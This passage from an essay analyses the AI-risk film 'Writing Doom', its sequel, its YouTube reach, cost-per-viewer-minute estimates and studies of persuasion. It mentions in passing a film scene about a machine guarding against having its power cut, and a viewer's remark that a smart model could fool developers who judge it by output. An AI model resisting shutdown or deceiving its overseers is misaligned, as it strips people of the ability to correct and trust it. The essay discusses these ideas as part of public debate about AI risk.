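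A commenter quoted by Pluimers wrote an extra scene that tries to close this gap. Asked how the machine would kill everyone, Max gets Jerry to agree that Gail may never reveal the answer, then writes down one possible way and passes it to her. She reads it and is horrified, because it would work. Jerry asks to see it and they refuse. Max then challenges him to stop the plan without knowing what it is. The scene is more exciting than Max's "I don't know" in the real film, and it puts Jerry in the position of facing an opponent who can see further than he can. But Shepherd's version, though flatter, is more honest, because the extra scene uses an actor's frightened face in place of a plan the audience never sees.

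The comments Pluimers chose are a small and friendly sample, but they suggest what viewers remember. One praises the five-year-old hiring a chief executive, another singles out the tree and the guitar, and another calls "Maybe it won't happen" the most terrifying statement. None is about what happens to a character. A commenter who had worked on machine learning since before the chatbot boom was delighted to hear familiar arguments made "with comedy and wit".

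Shepherd discussed some of these choices in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. The host, Gus Docker, studied philosophy and computer science and is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, according to the institute's *Gus Docker*. Nearly half of the 63-minute conversation was about craft, from humour to alternative characters. They then spent about ten minutes on popular video formats and three on AI in filmmaking. The longest single segment, about 13 minutes, was about how people will find meaning in an increasingly automated world.

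### A machine imagined as a child

Shepherd's next film on the subject, "Seat at the Table" (2026), gives a character named Eva a personal stake. She visits her father's AI company and meets its main system, Liam, whom she imagines as a polite, precocious boy. The company's co-founder says the newest version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva starts to wonder whether her father can control what he has made.

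In the first film's longest analogy, humanity is the child and the AI is the adult it hires. Here the AI is the child, at least in Eva's mind, and a parent is supposed to be in charge. This analogy is friendlier and easier to grasp, but it carries the same risk as the guitar speech, since viewers may take a polite boy for an accurate portrait of the software. Presenting it as Eva's view is a sensible precaution, because she can turn out to be wrong about Liam. The premise is also more or less the "normal AI story" that the producers asked for. It is set at a company with a product to release, where the people who built it disagree about whether it is safe.

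Shepherd made *Writing Doom* for people who know fairly little about AI. In her forum post, *Seat at the Table*, she wrote that she wanted to show them quickly how far AI has come and "what this technology actually is". Early drafts focused more on the risks, and she got into "a real tangle" with them. Then she remembered that the subject had first attracted her because it was interesting, so she put a sense of wonder into the script. She thinks the film is far better for it.

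She has since decided to change course again. She thinks AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". The usual response is to show how good the future could be. FLI tried this with its worldbuilding contest, and Beatrice Erkers, one of the judges who gave Shepherd her prize, loved a runner-up's story because it was "not all doomy" and ended with some hope. Shepherd wrote that positive visions do almost nothing for her, "for some reason", but she was describing her own taste and offered no evidence about audiences. She plans to try "making prevention sexy" instead.

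Shepherd is still keeping the idea for her next film private. She called it "a delicate little flame" and said that she might change her plan if "Seat at the Table" flopped. In *Development time for next film project*, her application on the funding site Manifund, she asked for a small grant to cover her time until she had something concrete to pitch. She expected the money to bring the film forward by two or three months by letting her start sooner and avoid corporate work. She said it might be wasted if she didn't reach a pitch in time, or if she found that the idea was unworkable or the wrong thing to focus on. She had not yet raised anything for the project. As part of an experiment, Manifund had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rate the application. It rated her a good bet but noted that the proposal was vague about the film's content.

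The writers in "Writing Doom" turn to prevention, but the film ends as they start work on it. "Okay, let's workshop it," somebody says, and the music comes up. They have found an enemy the heroes could beat, but they have not written a scene in which anybody tries. That is harder because governance and international collaboration happen largely in meetings, and although Shepherd has made an entertaining film about a meeting, successful prevention leaves no disaster to film.

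## How many people the film reached and what it changed

"Writing Doom" had about 500,000 YouTube views in September 2025, eleven months after its release. Shepherd gave the figure as 1.2 million in her 2026 application to Manifund, which she wrote after winning her award in June and which Manifund's AI rated on 14 October. The film gained about 700,000 views in at most 13 months, which means it drew viewers at least as fast in its second year as in its first.

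That may be unusual, judging by two far more popular videos about AI risk from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reported that views of both had tailed off by the end of the year they came out. The more popular one, which retells "AI 2027", a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, had 8.9 million views by then, more than seven times the later figure for Shepherd's film.

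YouTube's recommendations probably brought in many of the later viewers. The LinkedIn post *Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) describes coming across the film while scrolling through the site and watching it to the credits. The published counts cover only YouTube, so they exclude any festival or classroom audiences. They also count viewings rather than people, including repeat viewings and those abandoned after a minute.

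### Minutes per dollar

In September 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which videos about AI risk give donors the most for their money. Both had an interest in the answer, since Manifund, where Chen works and through which Abramovitch makes grants, had funded several such videos. Their unit was the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, which they then adjusted for quality:

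*quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message*

Where creators did not send their own data, Chen and Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The last three factors are matters of judgement:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. It usually falls between 1 and 10, though an audience of just the US president might score a billion.
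- **Fidelity** is how well a video gets an important idea across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. If two minutes of a video are worth one of his, it scores a half.
- **Message** runs from −1 to 1, according to how closely the video's message matches what the person doing the rating wants people to hear.

They divide the result by the cost of the video. To calculate the cost, they count unpaid work at a market rate, because the creator could have been earning money elsewhere, and subtract income from advertising and sponsors. Good channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

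A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how "Writing Doom" would do and offered a rough estimate:

*507,000 views × 27 minutes × 1/3 watched = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes*

At a cost of $20,000, that is 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. But the $20,000 is the grand prize, and the commenter wasn't sure it had covered Shepherd's costs and time. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and wrote *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, believed she had spent less than $20,000, perhaps less than $10,000, though he accepted that her own time would raise the total. Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, valued a year of his work at $100,000 for the study. If Shepherd spent half a year on the film at that rate, plus $20,000 in expenses, the film would have cost $70,000.

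| Views | Assumed cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 507,000 | $20,000 | 228 |
| 1.2 million | $20,000 | 540 |
| 1.2 million | $10,000 | 1,080 |
| 1.2 million | $70,000, with half a year's work | 154 |

Cost affects the result most, changing it sevenfold across the plausible range. Using the newer view count slightly more than doubles the result, and the share watched matters least. Messinger measured shares of 29% and 35% for the two 80,000 Hours videos, which are somewhat longer than Shepherd's film, and those shares would give 470 and 567 instead of 540. But an average of one third could mean that a third of the viewers saw the whole film and the rest left at once, or that everybody left after nine minutes, long before the writers turn to prevention.

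The commenter's 228 falls between 150 and 300, but it can't be compared with that range because it has no quality adjustment. That adjustment can matter more than the cost. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined quality score of 0.2, and Trazzi gave it 2.7. Applying those scores would change 228 to 46 or 616.

The two 80,000 Hours videos are a fairer comparison. Messinger's costs and watch hours work out to about 525 and 145 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar for them, including staff time. If I include Shepherd's time at my assumed half-year rate, "Writing Doom" roughly matches the lower figure.

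Either figure is far above the 10 viewer-minutes per dollar that Chen and Abramovitch calculated for paying people the world's average wage to watch.

Shepherd could settle the question of cost, and may have done so privately. Abramovitch told the commenter that she had sent him numbers. He later told the commenter that he had added the film to his unadjusted table and would try to work out the quality adjustment, but he did not repeat her numbers in the discussion.

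The audience factor would probably count against Shepherd, because it gives more credit for reaching likely researchers than for reaching the newcomers she had in mind. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high score partly because three people had told him that they worked in AI safety thanks to Miles's videos. The commenter did not expect "Writing Doom" to produce researchers, but thought it had helped to make AI risk a more respectable subject among the general public.

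### What a minute is worth

Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar. Trazzi's short TikTok clips came first with 217, while the 80,000 Hours channel had 36. "Writing Doom" would have scored 25 at the time if it cost $20,000. Abramovitch replied that each further minute is worth only slightly less, and asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less.

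Neither had data. Dickens's view fits a story less well than an explainer that puts its main point first. The scene about cutting the machine's power means little to someone who hasn't heard why the machine would guard against it, and the speech about losing depends on the failed game before it, so some later minutes of "Writing Doom" may be worth more than the first.

Trazzi wanted to count what viewers do. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with a much larger channel, Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn, led to far fewer emails. He thought this was because the first video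 was only about sending the email.

Trazzi also wanted original videos to get extra credit, and his main example was "Writing Doom". Shepherd wrote her own screenplay, while many other videos retold "AI 2027". He thought that if someone watched five of those retellings and "Writing Doom", Shepherd's film would change their mind much more than the average retelling would. This is only his guess, but it is plausible, since a viewer would learn little from a fifth retelling.

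His two proposals also conflict. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* multiplies all its factors together, including the number of successful calls to action per view, so a film that prompts no traceable action scores zero, however original it is. Trazzi acknowledged part of the problem, warning that some videos may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, raised a more basic objection, that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or behaved differently afterwards. He preferred to ask people the same question before and after. At the start of his own AI workshop, about 10% of participants rated the AI revolution as important as the evolution of humans, and by the end about 40% did. Percy acknowledged that he was promoting his own format, but his objection applies to every figure in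 the table above. Messinger concedes much the same about the 80,000 Hours videos. Her estimates of the value of an hour of watching range from a three-hundredth to a third of the value of an hour spent reading the organisation's website.

### What viewers wrote

Some of the YouTube comments that Pluimers collected suggest that viewers understood the film. One compared humanity's future to that of highland gorillas, which people have pushed into ever smaller areas without trying to eliminate them. The film illustrates this indifference with ants and a dam, so the viewer had understood the point well enough to find another example. Another viewer, an undergraduate studying machine learning, said the film "really hits hard" and explained that developers judge a model by its output, which makes it easy for a smart model to fool them.

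These are anecdotes from people who chose to watch and comment, and the undergraduate already knew the field. They cannot show how the film affects someone who has never thought about superintelligence. Pluimers liked the film enough to mark its first anniversary but doubted that superintelligence would arrive in his lifetime, which suggests that people can enjoy the film and follow its argument without feeling any urgency.

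### Experiments on changing minds

The closest experiments used articles, talks and short videos rather than fiction. In a pilot study that shares some of the film's material, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article based on Cotra's story of the child who inherits a company. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The analogy can evidently work in an article that takes a ninth of the film's running time to read. But people who have just read a warning may report more concern because they can tell that the researcher expects it.

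An older set of ten surveys, with 50 people in each, tested several articles and videos about extinction risk from AI. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. Awareness of the risk rose in 40% of participants, and videos were more effective than articles. The surveys did not measure how long these changes lasted. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, has since estimated that its media work has a lasting effect on 22% of the people it reaches.

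A live event produced a larger shift. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard in March 2026 about "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Among 89 people with matched answers from before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. An audience with a median estimate of 50% beforehand is hardly typical of the public, and the survey had no comparison group. It also measured opinions straight after the event, when they were likely to have moved furthest.

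In the Harvard survey, though, people who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the shift). If that holds for films, newcomers who find "Writing Doom" through a recommendation could be more open to persuasion than the enthusiasts in its comments.

Short videos can also change what people think an AI system is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used five-minute videos that gave the same information about language models but framed it differently. As the title indicates, presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. The study was not about risk, but it somewhat supports the worry that the guitar speech could lead viewers to imagine a machine with feelings.

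The most discouraging result comes from a climate study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), which tested emotional stories, written as letters from the future, on parents in the United States. The letters increased empathy, but the researchers found no consistent evidence of a change in behaviour. They suggested that a single exposure may be too little to shift deeper beliefs, and most people who see "Writing Doom" presumably see it only once. Shepherd's viewers may be easier to persuade, though, because many of them will have no settled opinion about superintelligence, whereas Americans have argued about climate change for decades.

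A direct test of the film's effect on viewers would not be hard to design. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a vivid near-future scenario and a baseline magazine article about AI that avoids existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read sets of articles, including a "Doomsday" set used to check that one session could shift opinions at all. Researchers could combine the two designs by showing "Writing Doom" to one group and an unrelated comedy of the same length to another, then questioning both again a month later. A third group could read Cotra's story instead, to test whether the actors and jokes add anything to the argument.
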